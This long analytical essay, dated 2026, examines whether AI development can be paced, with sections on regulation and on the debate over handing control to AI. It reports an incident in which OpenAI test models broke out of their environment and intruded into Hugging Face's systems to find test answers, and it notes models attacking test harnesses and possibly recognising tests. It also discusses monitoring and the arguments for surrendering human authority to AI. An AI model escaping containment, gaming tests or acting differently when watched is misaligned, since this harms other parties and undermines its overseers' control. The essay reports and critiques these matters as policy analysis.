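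ControlAI is right about the wording, since Clark told CNN that the industry is like a car with a gas pedal and no brake pedal, and somebody who wants brakes may still intend to drive fast. But brakes take time to build, so people who want a pause now and people who might want one later both have a reason to start building them. A more serious problem is that Anthropic's promise depends on inspectors confirming that its rivals have slowed down. Nobody can confirm that yet, so for now Anthropic can keep its promise without changing anything.

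The Internet Governance Project (2026), an academic group, objected for the opposite reason. It disputes that recursive self-improvement would lead to an autonomous, all-powerful system, and if it is right, the brakes would be a waste of effort.

At the end of July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately setting the pace of automated AI development. Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta were among the signatories (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories didn't ask any company to slow down, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause".

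*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list of signatories made by the GitHub user akrolsmir on 28 July, lists 1,134 names. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. Almost a quarter signed anonymously. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the statement as companies, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Axios reports in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that OpenAI had also helped to shape the statement's language.

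Company leaders who had ignored the pause letter in 2023 could sign this one partly because it required nothing of them immediately. The signatories also asked for a way to hold every company to the same rules, which the earlier letter lacked. They said that no company could risk slowing down alone. They were asking the government for inspections, and perhaps penalties, that would make slowing down the better move in the game between two developers. They would have had no reason to ask if they had believed that nothing could alter the pace of AI.

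### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of two models when they left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and test materials. OpenAI had not intended this. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that the models were looking for the answers to their test. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

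Some people took the incident as a sign that humans cannot direct such systems. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, told Kahn and Forlini that AI models are "fundamentally unpredictable and ultimately uncontrollable" and that he expected more incidents. A Platformer columnist complained in *A big week for AI denialism* that few people seemed ready to acknowledge the implications of the first publicly known attack of its kind.

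Others saw an ordinary engineering failure, and much of their evidence came from OpenAI. The company admitted in August that its monitoring had not covered every training run and test in which models used tools. It later said that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. In a technical report, it accepted that it could have reacted sooner, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In *Some Thoughts on the OpenAI/HuggingFace Incident* (2026), the security researcher Nathan Hamiel said his colleagues were losing their minds over the incident and urged them to put it in perspective.

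These two readings are compatible. When a dog gets out through an open gate, the owner should have shut it, but the dog also wanted to leave. Better gates work only as long as the owner finds every gap before the dog does. Nobody at OpenAI had asked the models to enter another company's systems, and OpenAI wrote that the models went to "extreme lengths" for a narrow goal. This supports the escape argument's second premise, that training doesn't reliably produce the goals developers intend.

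The incident provides no such support for the third premise, that a system with a large enough advantage would defeat attempts to correct it. A company much smaller than OpenAI contained these models, and OpenAI then deactivated the unreleased one and blocked its researchers from accessing it. But stopping these systems doesn't show whether people could stop a far more capable one.

OpenAI later built a test based on the incident, in which models faced very hard tasks and could attack the surrounding systems instead. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models from July, tried to attack them in 56% of the tests when run without production safeguards. Its successor, Astra, never did. This is good evidence that developers can train a model to behave better, which counts against Yampolskiy's word "uncontrollable". It is weaker evidence about what Astra would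 do outside a test, because a more capable model may also be better at recognising tests.

Hugging Face's defenders first tried to use a leading American AI model against the intruder, but its safety restrictions interfered, so they switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Restrictions meant to stop attackers can also hinder defenders, and a rule about AI's cybersecurity abilities has to allow for both. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack for others to study and to provide $100 million in computing power for building defences (ITPro, *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*).

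### OpenAI's pause

The incident led to the only known case in 2026 of a leading company interrupting its most advanced training for safety reasons. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks while it strengthened its test environments and extended its monitoring. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

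OpenAI was also cautious because early tests suggested that Astra might reach the "critical" level of cybersecurity ability in the company's safety policy. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI had pledged to pause development at that level until it had better controls. On 7 August it said it was slowing Astra down. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading laboratory had previously slowed its own model over cybersecurity.

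Outside experts estimated that investigating the incident used between $4 million and $15 million of computing power, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of that needed to run the models it watches. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

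OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, 38 days after disclosing the incident. On 1 September it announced that Astra had reached the critical level and that its safeguards were good enough for release, with tighter limits on who could use its most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

This is the clearest case of a stated choice changing what a company did. OpenAI had set a threshold in advance, and it delayed a valuable model when the model came near. It also slowed down without waiting for its rivals, which the leaders of several AI companies say they can't do. But OpenAI's models had just broken into someone else's systems, so it had unusually strong reasons to be careful, including its reputation and the risk of lawsuits. It could also keep selling its existing products during the pause. The case therefore shows that a leading company can stop for a few weeks after an embarrassment,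 but leaves open whether one would stop for a year because an argument persuaded it.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, thought the pause was a positive sign. In her view, pacing AI means companies giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than waiting for a fixed period. By that measure, whether 38 days was enough depends on whether OpenAI met the standard, which OpenAI both set and judged. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), which quotes Toner, adds that the company's head of safety systems and several other senior safety and ethics staff had recently left.

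### Powers that governments already have

Governments can require things of every company at once, but much of what they have announced is still only a proposal.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What has changed so far |
|---|---|---|
| EU powers over general-purpose AI models | In force since 2 August 2026 | The EU has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic |
| US export controls on AI | In force | Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks, and Chinese developers have less access to chips |
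| US executive order of June 2026 | In force, but voluntary | The government has asked companies to submit models for testing |
| AI Kill Switch Act, FRONTIER Act, MONITOR Act and SAFE AI Act | Proposed | Nothing yet in law |

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate the most widely used kinds of AI model, restrict their sale in Europe and fine the companies behind them up to 3% of annual worldwide sales. At its third-quarter revenue rate, Anthropic's maximum fine would be about $2 billion. In October, the Commission's AI Office was examining how OpenAI and Anthropic contain and test their models, after agents from both companies got into other firms' systems. In early December, it was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, and formal investigations could begin before the end of the month, according to Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic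 replies as probes loom*.

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that the exemption covers tests inside a laboratory. If they are right, the EU has a serious gap in its powers. One of the models in the Hugging Face incident was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to sell. Recursive self-improvement would also begin inside a laboratory, possibly long before a company had a product to sell.

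The American approach is much weaker on paper. In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to voluntarily submit their most capable models for government cybersecurity tests before release. His administration went further in practice. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into versions with different restrictions. Nolan describes this as a period of restricting and selectively releasing models "with few rules or transparency".

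A president who opposed AI regulation held back the newest models of two leading companies within about two months. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that no government can restrain a profitable technology. But it doesn't show that the government was directing AI well, because without published rules outsiders can't tell which danger officials were trying to prevent or whether they succeeded. The restrictions also applied to what customers could use. GPT-5.6 Sol went through this process and was still involved in the July incident, because that happened in an internal test.

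More formal oversight may follow. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

Export controls on chips instead limit how much computing power a developer can get. Since 19 November the United States has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). Chinese developers had been renting time on such chips overseas. One of them, Moonshot, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access completely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten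 Chinese AI model development* (November 2026).

If Moonshot's estimate is right, this would be a far longer delay than any company has imposed on itself. But the United States designed the controls to hold back a rival, and they could make AI development either safer or more dangerous. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a leader with a bigger margin can take more safety precautions, but greater enmity between competitors makes the race more dangerous. The controls could add to that enmity, since a Chinese government that sees them as an attack may become more determined to win.

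Some chips also get past the controls. At hearings early in December, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about allegations that Megaspeed had diverted Nvidia's chips to China. Huang said he had been unaware of it. Inspectors for an international agreement on AI would have a similar problem, since they would need to know where the chips were.

### Bills before Congress

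House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus among lawmakers and a president still opposed to regulation. Four proposals are especially relevant to whether people can slow or redirect AI.

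The AI Kill Switch Act was part of lawmakers' response to the summer's incidents, according to a news article on the website of its sponsor, Rep. Ted Lieu. A kill switch shuts a system down in an emergency. Wiener pointed out in 1960 that an off switch doesn't help people who don't know when to press it. OpenAI could presumably have stopped its tests in July at any moment, but it didn't yet know that they had caused an attack. A switch is therefore of little use without good monitoring.

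Republican Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the incident. It would have required independent audits and incident reports from the largest developers, and set uniform national standards to avoid differing state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, has since produced a revised version that leaves stronger state laws in place and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte hasn't formally joined it.

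Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect write the administration's current practice into law. That could be a large improvement even if officials made the same decisions, because companies would know the rules and courts could check whether officials had followed them.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two Democrats and one Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. This would close the gap left by rules that apply only to products. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people, which would have given OpenAI a financial reason to prevent such actions.

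The same draft would let a federal AI testing body, CAISI, limit how quickly a company's models gain abilities and require "meaningful human oversight" of their development. Hashim and colleagues say this would allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. In the growth equation, a temporary pause only postpones an explosion. A rule that keeps humans doing an essential part of the research could prevent one by lowering the returns r, provided that the overseers had time to review the work before approving it.

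Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, although the government could order emergency halts almost immediately. If it became law on January 1, 2027, most of its rules would take effect in July 2028. Shane Legg thinks minimal AGI is more likely than not to arrive before 2028.

The employees' July statement, which discussed pacing, could have led to the December bill that would let a regulator set the pace, but the dates alone don't show that it did. The Hugging Face incident happened at about the same time and gave lawmakers a separate reason to act.

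### Contracts, rivals and shareholders

Anthropic says it would like the world to be able to slow down, but it has signed contracts that would make slowing down very painful. It has about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion. At that rate, covering the commitments would take about 13 years of revenue, so the company needs to keep growing quickly.

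Investors add to the pressure. Anthropic filed confidentially to go public the same week it published its proposal for an option to pause, shortly after a funding round had valued it at $965 billion. OpenAI was also racing to list its shares. Nolan reported that some observers suspected Anthropic of stirring up excitement before the sale. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had earlier accused the company of using safety to get rules that would slow its rivals, which Anthropic denies.

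These suspicions don't show whether the proposal is good. The spending commitments are more informative because they affect what Anthropic can do, however sincere it is. A company that paused training new models could still sell its old ones, as OpenAI found in August. But a long pause would leave it paying for computers it had ordered for much larger models, while customers moved to any rival that kept training.

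The pressure comes from decisions that people made, including how many chips to order and when to sell shares, though from the outside it can look like technology developing by its own logic. Each decision limits the next. Regulators who want a pause to remain possible could therefore examine companies' contracts as well as their models, for example by asking whether a company could survive six months without a new model. The determinist is right that a company may eventually be unable to afford to stop, but it had earlier chances to avoid that position.

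### Weaknesses in encryption

In the most recent case, researchers at the rival companies Anthropic and OpenAI were testing unreleased models when they separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. Both companies told the US government. According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (December 2026), the National Security Agency asked them to pause this research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency.

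In a joint statement published on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or say exactly when they had made the discoveries. They were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. They also planned to move their own systems to newer encryption, which relies on different mathematics, by mid-2027 instead of several years later. They did not announce a pause and, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, argued that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

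Vinge made much the same argument about superhuman intelligence, but it is more convincing for encryption. The weaknesses in encryption already existed, and an adversary could find them even if American companies stopped their research. Finding them early gives everyone else time to switch to safer encryption. A dangerous self-improving system doesn't exist until somebody builds it, so building one early doesn't give people time to prepare in the same way. Someone can therefore accept the companies' reason for continuing their encryption research but reject the same reason for continuing to automate AI research.

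The joint statement is also the closest that leading AI companies have come to coordinated restraint. Each company withheld something that would have made it famous, and each could expect the other to do the same. But they kept their models, customers and research programmes, and the government was involved throughout. Leading developers have not yet slowed training together under rules that outsiders could check. Nobody knows whether companies would keep to such an agreement, or whether inspectors would catch a company that broke it.

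## What developers and the public say about who should decide

An agreement to slow AI down would not settle who should be in charge if superintelligence arrives anyway. In the autumn of 2026, people in the industry began publicly arguing about this. Some of them expect or even want a handover, the deliberate transfer of major decisions about society from humans to AI systems. Their statements are good evidence of what they assume, but several of them work for competing companies with products to sell.

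### An outcome that people expect but may not want

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, is head of strategic futures at OpenAI. In a lecture at Harvard in October 2026, he said that much of the industry has accepted a future in which AI surpasses human intelligence and increasingly runs companies and governments. "The silent consensus is not consensus because people agree it is good," he said, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). He thinks the consensus exists because people share an intuition that this future is inevitable. OpenAI published a version of the lecture in November as *The Silent Consensus* (2026), with a note that the views are Ball's own.

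Ball says he despises this consensus, and his main evidence against it is the labour market. He thinks that if people who hold the consensus view had heard a description of today's AI five or ten years ago, they would have predicted far more unemployment and loss of human power than there is. This is a guess about what people would have said. Employment is also a loose measure of control, since a country could have plenty of jobs while machines made its important decisions. But Ball's point fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that people adopt a technology much more slowly than engineers improve it.

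Ball instead wants "a positive vision for our institutional future", in which people use AI to expand their own abilities. This is more an aim than a plan, and he admits it could fail. If companies run by AI start to beat companies run by people, he said, many basic principles of liberalism "may well have to go out the window". His alternative therefore also depends on a forecast that people with AI tools can keep up with AI working alone. In chess, teams of humans and computers beat the best programs in the 2000s, but a human partner now adds little. Business differs from chess because a legislature can require companies to have a human director, though a country that does so may lose trade to one that doesn't.

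Insiders' agreement that handover is inevitable would be strong evidence if each had reached that conclusion independently. But someone who expects it because the other laboratories won't stop is relying on a belief about other people's beliefs. A whole industry could become confident in this way without anyone finding out whether stopping is possible.

In *Handing over humanity*, the science writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) quotes an employee of a large AI company who reasons in much the same way. Permanent rule by an AI was "not my preferred outcome", he told her, but he saw no other option after superintelligence, "which we cannot stop at this point". He added that it was still much better than everyone dying, his greatest fear. His argument assumes that superintelligence can't be stopped, which is a claim about politics. If that claim is false, he doesn't have to choose between AI rule and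 everyone dying.

According to *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Teslo later said that some people building AI want an outside force to stop them because they feel they can't stop on their own. They don't think stopping is impossible, and like a developer in the earlier game, they would slow down if the others did.

Teslo defines handover as a future in which humanity "cedes control of its future to a godlike AI" and lives on in comfort. She asks what democracy would mean in that future and when most of humanity would have consented to the handover. She also met people who would accept human extinction if something better replaced us, but she doesn't think that view is common.

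Nobody knows how many people in the field support handover. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, reports that Teslo estimated support at 30–40% of the AI safety community, and higher inside the companies. Teslo's figure did not come from a survey, and she had moved to San Francisco only three weeks before she published her essay. Supporters may also favor different things. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Teslo discusses, describes several versions of handover, and someone could support one and reject the rest.

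### Amodei and his rivals

On 25 November, *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026) reported that many people at Anthropic think humanity should give some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. Mills collected past remarks by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February he said that where lives or safety are at stake, people will "really want to turn it over" to AI. In 2024 he suggested that AI systems might one day lead research groups and give orders to the humans in them, and described a possible economy in which AI distributes resources based on what it thinks is worth rewarding in people. But he also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions.

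Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, quotes him as writing that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He opposes letting AI govern but thinks it is often desirable to let AI do a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, adds that he compared the question to old arguments about autocracy: a dictator might decide faster than a parliament, but that wouldn't justify having one.

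People disagree about whether to believe Amodei's denial. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he did not address his earlier remarks. Williams thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been more explicit. But Mowshowitz found the denial consistent with all the public statements by Amodei that he knew of.

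Most of the remarks are compatible with the denial. For example, a hospital can let a machine set insulin doses without letting it choose the health minister. The remark about distributing resources is harder to reconcile with the denial, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. But Amodei presented that economy as one possibility, and his critics would need to show that he recommended it.

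Amodei's rivals have used stronger language. Sam Altman, who says the singularity is near, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a conference in November. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Amodei accused unnamed executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", meaning that they repeat slogans about human control but build the same products as everyone else. He has a point, because any company, including Anthropic, can oppose handover in a speech and still sell systems that take over more decisions every year.

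All of them had reasons to sound reassuring. Anthropic had listed its shares the week before, and on the day of Amodei's post they fell below their first-day price. Mills reports that some AI leaders privately worry that talk of giving up decisions is feeding a public backlash. Their statements may therefore reflect what they think the public will accept more than what they would do with a superintelligence.

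Amodei's distinction between tasks and governing is hardest to apply inside his own company. In September Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code, according to The Straits Times. Writing software is a task, but writing the next Claude's code also helps determine what later systems will value and whom they will obey. Amodei seems to recognise this, since he says AI development may need to slow or stop where AI builds its successors without enough human supervision.

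### The argument that refusing costs lives

Supporters of handing control to AI often start with self-driving cars. About 40,000 people a year die on American roads. If AI drivers would halve that number, each year that people insist on driving themselves leads to about 20,000 avoidable deaths. They extend the argument to medicine, disaster prevention and eventually government, until refusing to hand over control looks irrational or even unethical.

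The argument has five premises, and people can accept some of them without the others.

| Premise | Factual or value-laden? |
|---|---|
| The system makes better decisions than people do | Factual, once people agree on what counts as better |
| Refusing to use it therefore costs lives | Factual |
| Saving those lives matters more than having people decide | Value-laden |
| What is true of driving is also true of governing | Both |
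| The system will stay as good once nobody can remove it | Factual, but very hard to test in advance |

The car example supports the first two premises, and most people would accept the third for driving. Governing is different because people don't agree on how to measure success. A government that cuts school spending to raise pensions makes some people better off and others worse off. A more intelligent system could better predict these effects, but somebody would still have to judge whose interests come first.

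Letting software drive is also easy to reverse. If an update made the cars dangerous, a regulator could order them off the road the next day. People who delegate a task keep the ability to take it back, but surrendering authority means giving up that ability for good. A strong argument for delegating can therefore offer little support for surrendering authority.

Suppose an AI system has a 90% chance of being sound and improving a country's decisions by 1 unit a year, and a 10% chance of being unsound and doing 10 units of damage a year. If people can remove a bad system after one year, the expected gain over 50 years is 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 10 = 44. If they can never remove the same system, the expected gain is 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 500 = −5.

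A supporter of handover can reply that people also make mistakes when they intervene. Suppose voters would foolishly scrap a sound system after ten years. Being able to remove it is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, which is still better than the −5 from surrendering authority. But if the chance that the system is unsound is 1% instead of 10%, surrendering authority is worth 44.5 and keeping it is worth 9.8. Surrender is therefore justified only if people have great confidence in the machine as well as a low opinion of human judgement. Present methods can't provide that confidence, since a model can behave well in a test because it recognises that it is being tested.

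People can also lose control of the powers they delegate to AI without ever deciding to give it up. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within 5 to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science. The right to remove a system would then be as little use as Wiener's off switch. Hospitals practise working without their computers in case the computers fail. A government could likewise practise working without AI, or it could make each delegated power expire unless a vote renewed it.

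### A philosophical case for surrender

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026), a blog essay written during a visit to Forethought, goes much further than Amodei. It argues that AI systems could be more virtuous than people, much cleverer, and fast enough to handle an intelligence explosion. It also argues that before a handoff, there should be strong evidence that the AI isn't scheming, and the AI should have stable preferences, be good at philosophy, and have proved itself on lower-stakes work such as running a company.

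The argument from speed is the weakest of the three. People would need decisions faster than they can make them only if they had already let AI development run at full speed. A slower pace would remove much of the need to hand over control, so the argument holds only if slowing down is impossible or has too many drawbacks.

Most of the case depends on how much better a future run by wise AI would be. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a world arranged by a compromise between reasonable moral views would have less than 10% of the value of the best possible world, and that the world people would produce by default would have less than 10% of the compromise world's value. The default would then be worth less than 1% of the best. Taken alone, these numbers would justify handing over control even at a 98% chance of losing everything, because a 2% chance of the best world would be worth more than the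 default. The essay doesn't recommend such a gamble, so it sets conditions. But someone who agreed with the essay on every fact about the AI, and thought a free, human-run world would be worth 90% of the best, would want more than a 90% chance of success.

Bentham's Bulldog also compares handover to representative democracy, in which voters already give power to others. But voters can dismiss their representatives at the next election. The essay says AI should stay willing to change its own mind rather than lock in its values, but that doesn't give people any power to change the AI. It suggests granting political rights to digital minds as one route to handover, and these minds might become so numerous that they made nearly all the decisions. Humans would then lose authority through ordinary voting, perhaps without holding a vote on handover itself.

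The essay's boldest reply to worries about democracy is that, on several plausible views, the quality of decisions matters, not whether people had a say in them. Amodei's statement about self-determination contradicts this, and no experiment could settle the disagreement.

### Alternatives to handover

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz dislikes handover but doesn't think its opponents have found an alternative. He thinks every other plan he knows of either involves something worse or wouldn't last long, except "to not build superintelligent AIs in the first place". He accuses AI companies of talking vaguely about democracy and hoping somebody will work out the rest later.

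He discusses one attempt at a plan, by the computer scientist Boaz Barak. Barak wants to use monitoring to keep people in control, and to keep well-behaved AI far enough ahead of badly behaved AI to contain it. Barak says the current path leads to a quick loss of control. His plan would need a cap on the rate of progress, and he doesn't know a good way to set one.

Mowshowitz has shown that a good plan is missing, but he hasn't shown that one is impossible. His alternative, a ban on superintelligence, needs much of the same oversight as Barak's, because inspectors would have to be able to tell what a laboratory is training. But a ban doesn't require anyone to keep control of a superintelligence afterwards, and people who hold the escape view will consider that difference decisive.

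An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" gives a reason to expect handover whatever people say about it. He wrote that it is "easy to be against handoff in principle", but that for decades the organisations that succeeded have been those that bet on machines, and they end up giving more and more of themselves to that goal. This is Dafoe's argument about competition applied to companies, and it has the same exception: governments can change what competition rewards.

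The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, objects to putting any one system in charge. He contrasts a "singleton", a single superintelligence built by whoever succeeded first, with a "plural" world in which nearly everyone has access to powerful AI. He expects the plural world to have accidents and crimes. But he argues that some of the worst catastrophes of the last century came from concentrated power, whereas the fear of runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments. He therefore puts the burden of proof on those who want a singleton. I. J. Good, by contrast, wanted only one ultraintelligent machine.

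Naam's history is a good reason to distrust anyone who offers to build a benevolent ruler. It is weaker evidence about whether humans would stay in charge, because the plural societies he admires were made up of people. Thousands of competing AI systems could push humans out of decisions as thoroughly as a single system could, as the theory of gradual disempowerment predicts. One of Naam's readers, Rod Deyo, added that diversity isn't automatically good and asked him to imagine a wonderful diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

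### What AI researchers say in surveys

Surveys can measure how common a view is, which quotations from executives and bloggers can't. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Grace, Stewart, Sandkühler and colleagues, is the largest survey of AI researchers and collected responses from 2,778 people in late 2023. All had published at leading AI conferences, and about 15% of those invited took part.

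The researchers' dates depended heavily on the wording of the question. They gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, but when asked about every occupation instead, they gave an even chance by 2116, 69 years later. The two answers should have been close, because an occupation is made up of tasks.

Their answers about risk are similarly inconsistent. The median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Others, asked about the chance of this happening because people couldn't control AI, gave a median of 10%, although that is only one of the ways it could happen. These medians show that many researchers take the danger seriously, but they are not reliable enough to use as measurements.

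Some of the dates also now look too late. The same researchers thought it would take about 27 years for AI to have an even chance of solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, but it took three. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) recounts how a mathematician at Anthropic used Claude to find a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, and released it in November 2026. Wang wrote the post against handover in response to that proof. The mathematician guided Claude, and one early result doesn't mean that every other date will prove too late, but it is a reason not to find the year 2116 very reassuring.

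Surveys are better evidence of what researchers want. About 35% of respondents to the 2023 survey said they would feel most optimistic if AI progressed more slowly over the next five years, while 38% preferred faster progress and 27% the current speed. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published its *Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*, which included a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. In that survey, 70% of respondents opposed halting research aimed at AGI until people could fully control such systems, but 82% thought that if private companies developed AGI, it should be publicly owned.

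### What the public says

The public is more cautious. The Future of Life Institute polled 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025 and found that 64% opposed developing superhuman AI, either permanently or until it is proved safe and controllable. Only 5% supported fast development without regulation. In January 2025 YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults for ControlAI, and 60% favoured a law against developing AI smarter than humans.

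Both organisations campaign against superintelligence, and their questions make caution seem to have little downside. Almost anyone would like a powerful technology to be proved safe first. Fewer might say so if the question mentioned that waiting could delay a cancer drug or give China the lead. The 64% also combines people who want proof of safety with people who want a permanent ban, and these groups would disagree about whether to build superintelligence if engineers ever proved it safe.

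Other polls measure attitudes to data centres. Castro cites a 2026 Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57% of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community and 77% worried that data centres would raise electricity costs. People can object to noise and higher bills without having any view about superintelligence. Their objections may still affect the pace of AI, because AI companies need data centres.

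In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) argues that Amodei can't claim to support democratic control of AI while racing to build machines that replace people. "No one voted for this," he writes, "nor would they if given the chance." The polls give him some support, because they undermine any claim that the public has consented. They don't show whether a ban would work, since a large majority in one country has no power over a laboratory in another, and a superintelligence that escaped human control wouldn't be bound by a vote.

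It is less clear whom the public would trust to decide. In the YouGov poll, only 9% trusted the chief executives of technology companies to act in the public interest when discussing AI regulation. In 2024, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Among the public, 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. More than half of the experts shared each of these views.

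The political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes giving the decision to a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. Organisers usually choose the members of such an assembly by lot and give them time to hear evidence and debate it, so their conclusions should be better informed than poll responses.

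Independence from governments would make the assembly harder to capture, but governments could also ignore it more easily. Ireland's citizens' assembly led to the legalisation of abortion because parliament had set it up and then put the question to a referendum in 2018. France's assembly on climate change finished its work in 2020, and the government dropped or weakened many of its proposals. An assembly that told AI companies to slow down would need governments to enforce its decision, including those of the countries where the leading laboratories are.
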